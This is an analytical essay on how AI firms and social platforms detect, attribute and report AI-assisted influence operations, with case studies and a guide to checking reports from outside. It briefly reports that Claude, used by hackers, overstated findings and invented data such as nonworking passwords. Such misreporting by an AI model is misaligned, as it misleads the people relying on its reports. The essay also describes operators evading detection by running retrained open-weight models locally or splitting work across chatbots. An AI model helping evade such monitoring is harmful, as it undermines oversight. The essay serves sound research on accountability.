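OpenAI also made statements that deserve extra weight because they work against its interests and help its opponents. In its report, the company wrote that the data centre campaign tried to exploit "existing public concerns" and that it had found no sign of a meaningful effect beyond the operators' own activity. Nimmo told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that he saw no signs that the operators had succeeded. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI is not neutral but did not claim that foreign propaganda was driving the opposition.

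There is little sign that OpenAI was trying to look vigilant or advertise its model. The report has no impressive total of banned accounts. Much of what ChatGPT did was clerical, such as extracting usernames and removing hyperlinks. OpenAI also disclosed that its model had given general advice on data storage to a user designing a system to monitor "key persons" on social media, though the model had not explained how to collect the data.

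The policy motive fits the report better. OpenAI describes AI infrastructure as a foundation of American technological leadership and warns of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics", though neither phrase is needed to understand a few cartoons with almost no audience. The choice of subject also fits this motive, since OpenAI published a separate report on two tiny operations that related to its own business.

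The evidence that a company might claim too much in order to discredit its critics is mixed. OpenAI acknowledged that many people had sincere concerns about data centres, but it accepted weaker evidence for the attack on itself than for its other claims. TechSpot also objected that the report said the accounts "claimed" that data centres were raising electricity prices, when prices near data centres had in fact risen. Readers who did not know this might have thought the claim was part of the deception.

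OpenAI's interests seem to have influenced the choice of cases, the account of China's purpose and the claim about the X accounts that attacked the company. There is little sign that those interests distorted its findings about where the ChatGPT users were or how few people they reached. A better test would be whether OpenAI gives the same prominence to an equally small network of fake accounts that praises data centres.

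### How politicians, investors and the press used the report

Politicians and investors were already blaming China before OpenAI published anything. *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, reports that the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, claimed in May that some of the opposition was "foreign-sourced dark money". The fund manager Gavin Baker suggested on a podcast that the Chinese Communist Party might be funding a campaign. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and investor in a huge data centre project in Utah, accused two local organisations of working for the Chinese government.

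Both organisations rejected the accusation. One of them, Alliance for a Better Utah, said O'Leary had claimed that it was receiving millions of dollars from the Communist Party. NPR checked the group's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, similar to other years in the past decade. O'Leary did not respond to NPR's requests for comment.

These claims were about money for real activists, whereas OpenAI's evidence concerned fake accounts, so OpenAI's report did not support O'Leary's accusation. It was still politically useful. In early June, Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee had asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on foreign influence over data centres. Their letter cited the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency advocacy group that blamed Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American leftists. Gizmodo's *OpenAI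 Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* called OpenAI's report "a considerable boon" for Republicans making this argument.

On the day OpenAI published, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate influence "led by the Chinese Communist Party". *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, later described the users as "working on behalf of Beijing" and recommended sanctions against Chinese contractors and the officials who hire them. OpenAI had identified a likely contractor with provincial clients in one case and no institution in the other, so it had not shown that the central government ordered either campaign.

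Journalists also made the findings sound stronger than they were, especially in headlines. Gizmodo's subheading attributed the campaign to "State-backed Chinese hackers", although OpenAI had described no hacking. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) wrote that China was "likely" behind the operation, but the headline, *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, left out that word. Bloomberg's headline, *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026), implies an effect that OpenAI had looked for and not found.

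Researchers outside OpenAI were more cautious. Linvill told NPR that his team at Clemson University "haven't found much". He could not rule out that China was quietly paying influencers, but thought the people talking about data centres were "real people with real passions". He told Al Jazeera, in *OpenAI says China-based actors stoking opposition to AI data centres*, that China's AI work so far was "interesting but not effective", though it was improving every month.

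The research firm Graphika had followed opposition to data centres on several platforms for a year. Its analyst Dina Sadek said in WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* that Americans were leading the online debate. Graphika had found two possible exceptions and traced neither to a government. One was a network of accounts that used AI-generated avatars and sporadically mentioned American technology companies. The other was a set of Facebook pages, often with administrators in Bangladesh, that may have existed only to make money.

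Such pages can have much larger followings than the accounts OpenAI described. Axios's *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) describes "Indiana Life", a Facebook account in Bangladesh with 44,000 followers that repeatedly warned about data centres harming Indiana. Anger about data centres attracts clicks whoever posts about it, so a foreign administrator is poor evidence that a foreign government is involved.

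### X's disclosure in August

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, of which 200 had posted in ways that could manipulate the debate about AI and energy. Only 0.1% of the accounts were therefore relevant to data centres, but citing all 200,000 made the discovery sound far more important. Walker (2026) points out in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* that X's owner, Elon Musk, also has AI businesses that depend on data centres.

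Linvill checked the claim using a Clemson database that keeps posts from suspended X accounts, and called the episode a "non-story". He searched for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots, and found 90 posts, all from January. Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, reports that he identified at least 59 of the accounts, none of which had any engagement. They had posted two or three times each before X suspended them.

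Linvill's search does not cover all 200 accounts, some of which may have used other hashtags. But it shows that at least part of X's announcement concerned a campaign that had ended seven months earlier. The posts also closely match "Data Center Bandwagon". OpenAI had listed the same hashtag in June, and both sets of posts combined news about a capacity auction with AI-generated cartoons. If both sets came from the same campaign, X had not discovered a second Chinese effort, and Linvill's search supports OpenAI's finding that the first one reached almost nobody.

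X's announcement had 3.2 million views by 1 September, so it brought the campaign far more attention than the bots had. Alabama Daily News (2026) quoted the announcement in an article about the state's governor's race, in which the Republican candidate, Tommy Tuberville, had blamed China for part of the opposition to data centres. The Bitcoin Policy Institute also used the announcement. In Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*, the institute's Lyman accused Beijing of using "bot swarms" to magnify anger, though he conceded that the opposition was otherwise organic.

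Walker's headline said that China was "secretly fueling" the anger, but her article included evidence that the opposition was real. In a University of Pennsylvania survey in early August, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 12 percentage points more than in February and March. A few dozen accounts that nobody followed in January cannot explain that increase.

### The dispute over GTG-1002

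Linvill could test X's claim within a day or so because its screenshots contained a searchable hashtag. Anthropic gave outsiders much less to check in November 2025, when it reported a hacking campaign by a group it called GTG-1002. It said it had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It also said the hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them, with Claude doing 80–90% of the work and people making a few important decisions.

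Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators, such as network addresses the hackers had used. Other organisations could have searched their own records for these indicators, and researchers could have compared them with indicators from known Chinese groups. Without them, outsiders could not check the intrusions or the attribution. Anthropic also did not name the targets, which may have protected them but meant that outsiders could not ask them about the attacks.

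Some critics saw the report as marketing for Claude. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that companies were using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Meta had its own interest in this argument because it released open-weight models.

The text gives some support to the marketing explanation. Anthropic called this the first reported cyber espionage campaign that AI had orchestrated, and argued that the abilities Claude had shown also made it crucial for defence. Its announcement also mistakenly said at first that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second". The next day, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", which lowered the rate by a factor of hundreds.

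But a company that only wanted to advertise its model would probably have left out Claude's failures. Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, including passwords that didn't work. To its credit, Anthropic also quickly and publicly corrected its mistake about speed, but a mistake about something so basic is a reason to want more evidence for the 80–90% figure.

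The hacking cases in Anthropic's September 2026 collection make it easier to believe that Claude could have done what Anthropic described. But they come from the same company, so they are not independent corroboration, and they have no bearing on whether China sponsored GTG-1002. Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so some outsiders should be able to check its account. A victim could compare its server records with Anthropic's and publicly confirm the intrusion without releasing the records.

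## What goes unreported

Critics could dispute Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 because Anthropic had published it. When a company finds an operation and publishes nothing, outsiders rarely learn about it. They also never hear about operations that no company noticed. Readers cannot tell whether a company is withholding evidence or has none.

A network that praised the Indian army in Kashmir illustrates both situations. Its accounts posed as locals and criticised China and Pakistan. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied online manipulation, described the network but did not say who ran it because the group lacked credible evidence. Facebook's investigators had that evidence, according to The Wire's *Report Details How Army Used Fake Accounts to Target Kashmiri Journalists*. Location data for some accounts led them to a building in Srinagar that belonged to the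 army's Chinar Corps.

### What Facebook held back in India

The Washington Post revealed the Facebook investigation on 26 September 2023. Issuepedia (2023), a wiki, reproduces the main passages. The US-based head of Facebook's unit for coordinated inauthentic behaviour wanted to delete the network's pages. Executives in New Delhi objected, which delayed the decision for a year, until top executives ordered the deletion. Meanwhile, the army unit kept spreading disinformation that endangered Kashmiri journalists.

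Outlook India's *Meta's Indian Team Delays Action on Indian Army's Alleged Misinformation Campaign* attributes the delay to fear of antagonising the government and of legal consequences for local staff. Army officials also defended the operation to Facebook and Twitter as a response to Pakistani misinformation. The account of the company's motives comes from former employees, so it is weaker evidence than the location data.

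The risk to staff was a serious concern, since Indian authorities can arrest an employee in New Delhi much more easily than an investigator in California. That could justify leaving the army's name out of a report, but it is a poor reason to leave the accounts running, because Facebook could have removed them without naming anyone. The *META CIB & Threat Dashboard*, an unofficial compilation of the company's public record, has six entries for India up to the end of 2025, and none mentions the army.

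Facebook treated Pakistan's army differently. On 1 April 2019 it removed 103 pages, groups and Instagram accounts run by people linked to the army's public relations division. Together these had about three million followers. DFRLab's *Pakistan Army's Covert Social Network* describes how Facebook gave the names to outside researchers shortly before the takedown. The contrast suggests that Facebook was more cautious in India, where it had many more users to lose, though two cases can't establish a policy. In the same month Facebook also exposed networks linked to an Indian technology firm and to the opposition Congress party, so it was willing to name Indian operators, at least when they were not part of the state.

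Sophie Zhang, a data scientist who worked at Facebook until 2020 and went public the following year, described a similar case. She had found a network of about 50 accounts that benefited Vinod Sonkar, a member of parliament from India's ruling party. Facebook approved a takedown, then discovered that Sonkar's own account was in the network, which implied that he or someone with access to his account was probably involved. According to The Caravan's *How Facebook delayed action on inauthentic accounts benefitting BJP MP Vinod Sonkar*, the company then did nothing, though it had acted against similar networks. Zhang called this a "deeply unusual reaction".

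Facebook had already decided that the accounts broke its rules, which is the best evidence that Sonkar's position mattered. Facebook also took about 11 months to remove a network Zhang reported that supported Honduras's president. Meta's list of takedowns includes Honduras in July 2019, so a case can reach the public record even when the removal was very late.

A company can also claim too little in a report it publishes. Suppose the AI company in the ferry port case hopes to build a data centre in the neighbouring country. It could ban the nine accounts and stay silent, delay its report until the sale is over, or publish promptly but describe the agency as "a commercial actor in the region". Any of these would protect the data centre. The vague description would be the hardest to recognise as self-interested, because a company that did not know the agency's name would write the same thing.

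### Operators in friendly countries

American companies have sometimes named operators they could more easily have ignored. In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed networks of fake accounts that promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia. The companies gave data to Stanford and the research firm Graphika, which published an analysis that August. In November, Meta linked the network it had removed to people associated with the US military. The dashboard lists 12 target countries, including Iran, Iraq and Russia, and about $2,500 in advertising.

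OpenAI's first report on influence operations, in May 2024, named STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, as did Meta. The firm had used fake accounts to comment on the war in Gaza, mainly for audiences in the United States and Canada. Neither company identified a client. The New York Times reported the next month that an Israeli ministry had paid for the campaign, which the ministry denied. The companies exposed a firm in a friendly country, but the allegation against its government came from journalists. The companies may simply have lacked evidence of who paid, since payments would not normally appear in a chatbot's logs.

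Meta was vaguer about an Israeli network in its August 2026 report. It linked the network to "individuals based in Israel" and judged that the network worked for hire, probably for several clients, but it named neither a firm nor a client. Meta's investigators must have had some inside view of the operation, because they knew that the operators called their method of boosting posts with fake comments "Mother-Child".

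In the same report, Meta named three Russian organisations: the Social Design Agency, ANO Dialog and a public relations firm called Us-Media. The US Justice Department had already tied the first two to the Doppelganger campaign, which made them easier to identify. The unnamed Israeli firm could also sue more easily than a Russian firm under sanctions. Either reason would explain the difference in treatment without political favouritism. Meta also reported a network that supported Ukraine's military and traced it to a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria, which counts against the idea that Meta reports only on America's adversaries.

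Google reports the widest range of campaigns. Its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) includes 88 YouTube channels linked to the United States that supported the US government, and 239 linked to Ukraine that supported Ukraine. *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) adds campaigns linked to Britain, Canada and Denmark. But "linked to" is as vague as in Meta's reports, so these entries do not show that any government was involved.

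Google also leaves out names that it must know. It terminated 992 channels linked to India for supporting "an Indian political party", and 157 linked to the United States for supporting one American party and criticising another. Anyone who watched the videos would know which parties. A year earlier, Google's *TAG Bulletin* (2025) had named the Turkish Victory Party as the beneficiary of a campaign. There is a fair argument for leaving out a party's name, since the party may have had no part in the campaign that supports it, but the omission makes the finding harder for readers to check.

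### Pressure on the people who did this work

Twitter's *Disclosing state-linked information operations we've removed* reports that by the end of 2021 the company had released 37 datasets on campaigns from 17 countries, containing more than 200 million tweets. In its last big release, on 26 October 2022, Twitter gave approved researchers the posts of six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. Within a week, Stanford and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab published an analysis, which found that 84% of the networks' 705,864 tweets had received no likes.

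Elon Musk bought Twitter the day after that release and soon cut about half of its staff. Republicans in Congress, and journalists to whom Musk had given internal documents, then argued that platforms, researchers and government agencies had worked together to censor Americans. DiResta rejects this claim in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. During the 2020 election, the State Department's Global Engagement Center sent 15 tips to a research partnership that DiResta helped to run. The partnership passed nine of them to platforms, which made their own decisions.

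DiResta has an interest in defending that work, though the documents are public. Critics can reasonably object to government offices passing political posts to private companies, even if the offices never ask for a removal. Whether or not the critics are right, collaboration became risky. By early 2024 X had largely stopped sharing information with other companies, and Stanford's researchers found dozens of accounts on X that Meta had already identified as fake, 81 of them linked to China. The Stanford observatory then closed, which DiResta attributes to political pressure.

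The US government has also dismantled much of its own capacity to counter foreign influence operations. Congress let the Global Engagement Center's authority expire in December 2024, and the State Department closed its successor in April 2025. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, and in August the director of national intelligence announced deep cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center.

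It is hard to measure how many cases went unreported as a result. Nine useful tips in an election year is few, but an intelligence agency can occasionally provide something no company could find, such as an intercepted order. Every outside lead that Google credits in its bulletins for the first half of 2026 came from Meta or the Digital Forensic Research Lab. DiResta notes that nearly three months passed between OpenAI's report on the data centre campaign and X's announcement about what looks like the same network. She writes that in earlier years the companies would have talked to each other. The State Department may be changing course, since one of its contractors has advertised for analysts of foreign propaganda.

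### What the platforms still publish in 2026

Some platforms still publish detailed or regular reports. Meta reports less often than it did, and published none between May and December 2025, but its reports remain detailed. Google still publishes every quarter and lists far more campaigns than it used to. Microsoft publishes studies of selected groups instead of a regular list. Anthropic cites a July 2026 Microsoft study of hackers who targeted hotel guests through the Wi-Fi, but it covers espionage rather than influence work.

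X publishes very large numbers with little supporting detail. Digiday's *X brings back its transparency report for the first time since 2021* reports that the company resumed its general transparency reports in 2024. X later told British MPs that it had suspended 800 million accounts that year. Most of these had broken rules on spam and platform manipulation, according to The Daily Perspective's *X Claims Massive Purge of 800 Million Bot Accounts in 2024* (2026). X named Russia as the most active state behind attempts at interference, followed by Iran and China, but the 800 million figure covers all suspended accounts, not just those run by these states.

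X sometimes removes a network without announcing it. In early 2026, researchers at Clemson University identified 130 accounts that posed as ordinary people in Australia, the United States and the Philippines and promoted Chinese positions. The operators had hijacked all 27 Australian accounts from other users. X suspended the network after the news site Crikey asked about it, but did not answer Crikey's questions. Without Crikey, the public would probably not have heard of the accounts. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *X's pro-China takedown highlights a bigger transparency gap* (2026) contrasts X's silence about the network with its executives' claims of interference by millions of accounts, for which they have published neither a method nor data.

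### Operations that AI companies cannot see

Even a company that wanted to report every influence operation would miss many of them, most clearly those that use open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The prompts and answers stay on that machine, so the developer has no logs to search and no account to ban. Users can also retrain their copy so that it no longer refuses requests. An operator who rents an open-weight model from a hosting service leaves records with that service, but the service may never check them for propaganda.

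According to OpenAI, the Chinese law enforcement user who reported on "cyber special operations" described a programme that systematically used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. It mostly used locally run open-weight models, "especially (but not exclusively)" Chinese ones, by the user's account. OpenAI could not confirm the account, and officials who want to look modern may exaggerate their use of AI. But the claim is plausible, because OpenAI had previously caught other users in China who wanted open-weight models for monitoring social media and writing phishing emails.

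The campaign against Sanae Takaichi shows how little of an influence operation an AI company may see. One account on the art site Pixiv labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, but OpenAI's models do not appear to have made them. If the official had been more careful and used a local model for the plan and the status report too, OpenAI would have seen nothing.

AI companies learn that an influence operation runs models locally when its operators also use a commercial chatbot. An operator who never uses one will not appear in the companies' reports, however large the operation is. This makes it difficult to say how common operations with locally run models are.

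Other operators split the work among several commercial models. In the "No Bell" case, the user asked ChatGPT for prompts to paste into Gemini, Google's model, and had ChatGPT alter an image that Gemini had apparently made. The image became the banner of a Facebook page about Kenya. OpenAI could see the articles, but Google might have seen only a request for a picture.

In the ferry port case, the agency could draft its comments with an open-weight model, translate them with one company's chatbot and draw cartoons with another's. The first company would see only complaints about a port being translated, and the second only cartoons of ferries. Neither would have much reason to investigate, so the operation could go unreported without either company hiding anything.

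Platforms are better placed to find these operations, because the posts have to appear somewhere. Meta found some use of generative AI in every influence network in its August 2026 report. It says it detected the networks through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts, which do not depend on which model the operators used. The report shows that these methods can catch operations that use AI, but not what share they catch, since it would not include a network that escaped them. When operators use an open-weight model, investigators also lack the prompts and work reports that have revealed so much about operators' employers and plans, even if Meta catches the network.

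### Why the number of reports is a poor measure

A longer list of published cases can mean that there were more operations, that a company hired more investigators, or that it changed what it publishes. Journalists and politicians often treat the number of published cases as the number of operations, which Anthropic warns against when it writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse".

Google's bulletins are a good example because their format is so regular. Counting the entries in three of them gives these figures:

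| Quarter | Entries | Entries naming a country of origin | Entries naming none | Channels in the continuing Chinese network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 28 | 28 | 0 | 7,735 |
| January to March 2026 | 91 | 82 | 9 | 5,952 |
| April to June 2026 | 158 | 80 | 78 | 9,173 |

The number of entries in Google's bulletins rose more than fivefold in a year, while the Chinese network grew by only about a fifth. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, entries rose by 74%, but the number that named a country fell by two, so the whole increase came from campaigns without a stated origin. Google may have found many more campaigns that it couldn't trace, or it may have begun to list a kind of case that it used to leave out. Its bulletins do not explain the change, so the increase in entries is no basis for saying that influence operations themselves rose by 74%.

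A single operation can also have several entries. In the 2025 bulletin, four continuing campaigns appear to have one entry for each month, accounting for 12 of the 28 entries. Counting each campaign once would reduce the total to 20.

Totals compiled by outsiders also have problems. The dashboard of Meta's reports gives 214 operations, but it omits the network from Honduras and lists a Bolivian government network from late 2022 twice, with at least $150,000 in advertising in one row and at least $1.1 million in the other. Meta itself has claimed a similar total, more than 200 takedowns since 2017, but the two aren't comparable because Meta's figure also includes espionage and groups that harass people or file false complaints.

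An ASPI article correctly reports that Google terminated more than 10,000 Chinese-linked YouTube channels in late 2025, but a few lines later it mistakenly refers to "millions" of accounts.

### Estimating what nobody found

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many animals they have not seen. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

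Two companies' lists of operations can stand in for the two batches. Suppose company A finds 20 operations and company B finds 15, and 3 are on both lists. Company A therefore found 3 of B's 15, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all operations, there must be about 100:

20 × 15 ÷ 3 = 100

The companies found 32 different operations between them, so about 68 remain undiscovered.

If the companies share tips, and this raises the overlap to 6 while the lists stay the same length, the estimate becomes 20 × 15 ÷ 6, or 50. The estimate has halved, and the estimated number of undiscovered operations has fallen from 68 to 21, even though the number of real operations has not changed.

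Companies share tips. Meta found the Burke Institute's accounts after OpenAI sent it information, and Google credited leads from Meta for four of its entries in the first quarter of 2026. Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) credits Google with a lead on an Iranian network and connects that network to the STORM-2035 activity that OpenAI and Microsoft had reported. The four companies' records of Iranian activity therefore partly resulted from one another's work.

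The method needs several other assumptions, and most of them fail for influence operations:

| Assumption | How it fails | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The companies search independently | They exchange leads and read each other's reports | Too low |
| Every operation is equally easy to find | Both companies tend to catch the large and careless ones | Too low |
| Both companies could find any operation | Some operators use only open-weight models, or only one company's service | Leaves out operations neither company can see, but can be too high if the companies have different users |
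| Analysts recognise the same operation on both lists | Each company uses its own names and may split or merge cases | Too high if they miss a match |
| The set of operations stays the same | Operations start, stop and divide, as Doppelganger did when it became several smaller campaigns | Could go either way |
| The lists contain everything the companies found | Companies hold cases back, or skip one that somebody else has published | Could go either way |

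Operations that neither company can detect can lower the estimate as much as shared tips can. Suppose there are 100 operations, but half of them use only open-weight models and neither AI company can detect those. The companies find 20 and 15 of the other 50. Even if they share no tips, about 6 operations should appear on both lists, because 20 × 15 ÷ 50 is 6. The estimate is again 50, which is correct for the operations the companies could have found but omits the other half. An analyst could not tell from the two lists whether the overlap of 6 came from tips or from chance.

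The overlap is also so small that a single matching error changes the estimate substantially. If an analyst fails to notice that "Data Center Bandwagon" and part of X's bot farm are probably the same campaign, the overlap falls from 3 to 2 and the estimate rises from 100 to 150. One extra match would raise the overlap to 4 and lower the estimate to 75.

Companies could make the calculation more useful by recording where each case came from. If 3 of company B's 15 cases began with tips from company A, an analyst could remove them, leaving 12 cases that B found without A's help. If A had also found 3 of those 12, the estimate would be 80. But the companies credit tips only when they choose to, and the correction would not account for operations that neither can see.

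For some other harms, Meta avoids the problem by sampling. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15% to 0.16%, based on material that reviewers label. A reviewer can recognise a violent picture by looking at it, but cannot tell from one comment about a ferry port whether its author is a resident or an agency. To measure influence operations this way, Meta would have to investigate every sampled account fully, and the sample would have to be very large. If one account in 100,000 belonged to an operation, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of containing none.

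## Checking a report from outside

Outsiders cannot investigate a random sample of accounts on somebody else's service, but they can test the cases that a company publishes. The work has seven steps:

1. List the claims separately, so that evidence for one does not pass for evidence of another.
2. Collect the indicators, and save a copy of every page before it changes.
3. Compare archives, domain records and account histories with the dates the company gives.
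4. Search for matching posts and articles, including ones the company did not mention.
5. Look for evidence from a source that does not depend on the company.
6. Test rival explanations.
7. Write down what nobody outside the company can check.

Checkers save pages early because operators often delete them once a report appears. It also helps to list the report's claims first, since a checker who starts from the company's conclusion tends to read any evidence found later as support for it.

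### Anthropic's 70 news sites

The case against LKM Company, the French advertising agency, is a good one to check from outside because Anthropic published a sample of the domains, the X accounts paired with them and the hosting identifier they shared. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published a check of the network. Batista (2026) told Brazilian readers in *Manipulação política antes das eleições?* that their country was among the targets, but warned that the figures and the attribution came from Anthropic's own investigation.

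Listing the claims shows that one is weakly supported. Anthropic wrote that the network changed its politics "based on whoever was paying at the time", although it could not confirm any customers. Anyone can read the opposing articles on the sites, but the claim that somebody paid for them is an inference.

The next step is to check the indicators. The published domains are only a sample, so a checker should ask Anthropic for the full list. If seven of the 70 sites did not belong to the network, a random sample of ten would include none of them about a third of the time, and a sample that the company picked might never include any.

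**Registration dates.** Anthropic reports that the operators registered the 70 domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025. Public records show the registration date, the registrar and often a country, though privacy rules usually hide the owner's name. If small news sites were equally likely to date from any week in the past five years, each would have about a 4% chance of falling in a given ten-week window, so 70 in one window could not be a coincidence. That reasoning fails if the investigator found the sites by searching for new domains, because the sites would all be new regardless of who ran them. Anthropic says it linked the sites through their hosting, which avoids this problem.

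**Hosting.** These sites shared a single deployment, meaning one running copy of the website software, and whoever controls it can change every site on it. That links the sites more closely than a shared hosting company would, since millions of unrelated sites use the same large hosts. If the deployment's identifier is visible in the pages or the server's replies, a checker can confirm that each domain uses it and search for domains that Anthropic missed.

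The publication times of the near-identical articles of 11 September 2025 are hard to check, because a site's owner can change the date on an article and the Wayback Machine may not have saved the page that day. The X posts that linked to the articles are better evidence, because each post has an ID number that encodes when X created the post, and the operator cannot alter that number. For example, the ID of the Sputnik Africa post that Anthropic matched to Claude's text in its Russian state media case gives a time of 11:24 UTC on 28 February 2026. Anyone who finds the ID of a post that linked to the LKM articles can calculate its time in the same way, even if X has since removed the post.

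**Account histories.** Anthropic counted about 70 X accounts that matched the sites and more than 250 that commented on their posts, most of them created in June and July 2025. X profiles show the month the account joined and, since late 2025, the country where it appears to be based. A VPN can distort the country but not the month. Once X suspends an account, readers can check these details only in archived copies of the profile.

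A search for matching text should include the articles that the network rewrote. Finding a real journalist's original report and two versions with opposite slants confirms Anthropic's description of the method, but does not show that Claude did the rewriting.

A checker looking for independent evidence on the agency could start with the French company register, which should show whether LKM exists and who runs it. Former staff, the hosting company and X might know more. Outsiders have made this kind of attribution before. In DFRLab's *Fake Cameroonian news sites spread pro-Russia, anti-France content* (2024), investigators downloaded 37,918 articles from one site, Ebene Media TV. They attributed the wider campaign to CSS Engineering, a Cameroonian business that others had already caught copying articles.

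### What else could explain the network

LKM might have built and hosted the sites while someone else wrote for them. A web agency can easily run many clients' sites on one deployment. Anthropic says it found a single Claude account and one standard set of instructions behind the articles, which counts against this possibility, but outsiders can't verify that finding.

The sites might also have had no political client. Anthropic found that the prompts specified three or four internal links per article and that the articles were designed to raise the sites' search rankings. An advertising agency can sell links from well-ranked news sites to businesses that want to rank higher. Political stories in 20 languages would be cheap filler for such a scheme, and fake commenters would make the sites look popular to buyers. A checker could test this by listing where the sites' outgoing links lead. Links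 to casinos and online shops would support the commercial explanation, though the agency could have sold both links and political coverage.

Anthropic's best reason to suspect a political customer is the material on the Democratic Republic of Congo, which generally supported the Congolese government. Anthropic describes a heavy focus on the country, but the 318 articles it counted are less than 4% of the 8,913. The fake accounts' behaviour is more persuasive. In the first weeks, most of the personas that followed the network's X accounts had ties to Congo, and the Congolese news page was the most shared. This suggests that somebody put extra effort into Congo, which selling links would not explain well.

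| Claim | What an outsider can check | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| One operator controlled the sites | Registration dates, the deployment identifier, the articles of 11 September | Sites missing from the sample, unless Anthropic supplies the full list |
| Claude wrote or rewrote the articles | The original news stories and the altered versions | The prompts and outputs |
| LKM was the operator | The company register, former staff, any business records that name the sites | How Anthropic connected the Claude account to the company |
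| Customers paid for the politics | Outgoing links, advertisements, which countries got extra promotion | Contracts and payments, which Anthropic had not seen either |
| Few real people responded | Views, replies and followers on X | The sites' visitor records |

If the public checks succeeded, a reader could be confident that the network existed and had one technical operator. The reader would still depend mostly on Anthropic for the operator's name, because no public record can connect the sites to one Claude account.

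### DCWeekly, without any company's data

Outsiders can sometimes prove from a site's published content that it used AI, and when it started. Linvill and Warren (2023) did this in *Infektion's Evolution* for DCWeekly, which posed as a Washington news outlet with 17 writers. None of the writers appeared to be real. The photograph of "Jessica Devlin", presented as an acclaimed correspondent, was of the author Judy Batalion.

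The Clemson researchers were tracing a false story that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had spent $1.1 million at Cartier in New York. Its only source was a video of a woman who claimed to have worked in the shop. The Italian site Open identified her as a student and salon manager in St Petersburg. The story appeared on news sites in Africa, then in Russian media and on DCWeekly. One of the African sites listed it with its sponsored content. At least 11 other invented stories followed a similar route.

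Until 20 September 2023, DCWeekly copied articles from other outlets almost word for word. From that day, searches for its sentences found no matches, but many of the articles had the same facts and pictures as Fox News stories published that day. The researchers estimated that under 1% of the articles contained a note from the language model about its instructions. Some of these notes mentioned a cynical tone towards the US government or a favourable view of Republicans. One stated that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated the article.

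The sudden change, the matching pictures and the notes are very strong evidence that the site used a language model. They are weaker evidence of which one, because a model's statements about its own identity can be wrong, and only OpenAI's records could settle the question. Linvill and Warren also ran the site's "About Us" page through GPTZero, a program designed to recognise AI text, which classified all 17 sentences as AI-written. This result adds little, because such detectors make mistakes and the page and the articles could have had different authors.

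DCWeekly was also the Russia-linked site in the persuasion study by Wack and colleagues, who used the switch as a natural experiment. They downloaded the site's posts after identifying the operation but before anyone exposed it, so the operators had no reason to delete evidence. WordPress, the software behind the site, numbers posts automatically, and the sequence had few gaps, which suggested that the record was almost complete. The analysis covered 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

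| Measure | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per day, relative to the busier period before AI | 1 | 2.4 |
| Average score for mentioning guns (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Average score for mentioning crime (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Average topic entropy per article | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The site had published less in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues sensibly used the busier months as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. They acknowledge that the operators may have changed other things at the same time, such as the number of staff. The operators certainly changed their sources, from mainly RT and The Gateway Pundit to Fox News and Russian state media, which could account for much of the extra crime coverage.

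The entropy figures are less convincing. Entropy is low when an article is about one topic and high when it mixes several. Wack and colleagues calculated it for each article and averaged the results, then concluded that the site covered a wider range of topics. But a site could publish 28 articles on 28 different topics and still have an average entropy of zero if each article covered only one. To support their conclusion, they would have to calculate entropy for all the articles in a period combined.

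The survey experiment used ten articles about Ukraine from each period and the answers of 880 American adults. It found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones, which had a small advantage that was not statistically significant. Readers also found the site about equally credible in both periods, with a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. Twenty articles is a small sample, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the two sets are equally persuasive. But the data are public, so outsiders can repeat the analysis, which they cannot do with Anthropic's or OpenAI's logs.

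### Who ran DCWeekly

The attribution also came from public traces. When the site relaunched in 2021, it shared a server address with several websites belonging to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida police officer who had moved to Russia. An early registration record listed the owner as "Mark Dugan". The site also shared a security certificate with the website of a firm connected to Dougan, and the first author on both sites was called "Devlin".

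A later check would have missed much of this. DCWeekly had since moved behind Cloudflare, a service that hides a site's real server, and Linvill and Warren needed a saved scan to recover the old address. The domain's age would also have misled a checker, because the domain had carried news-related sites since at least 2017.

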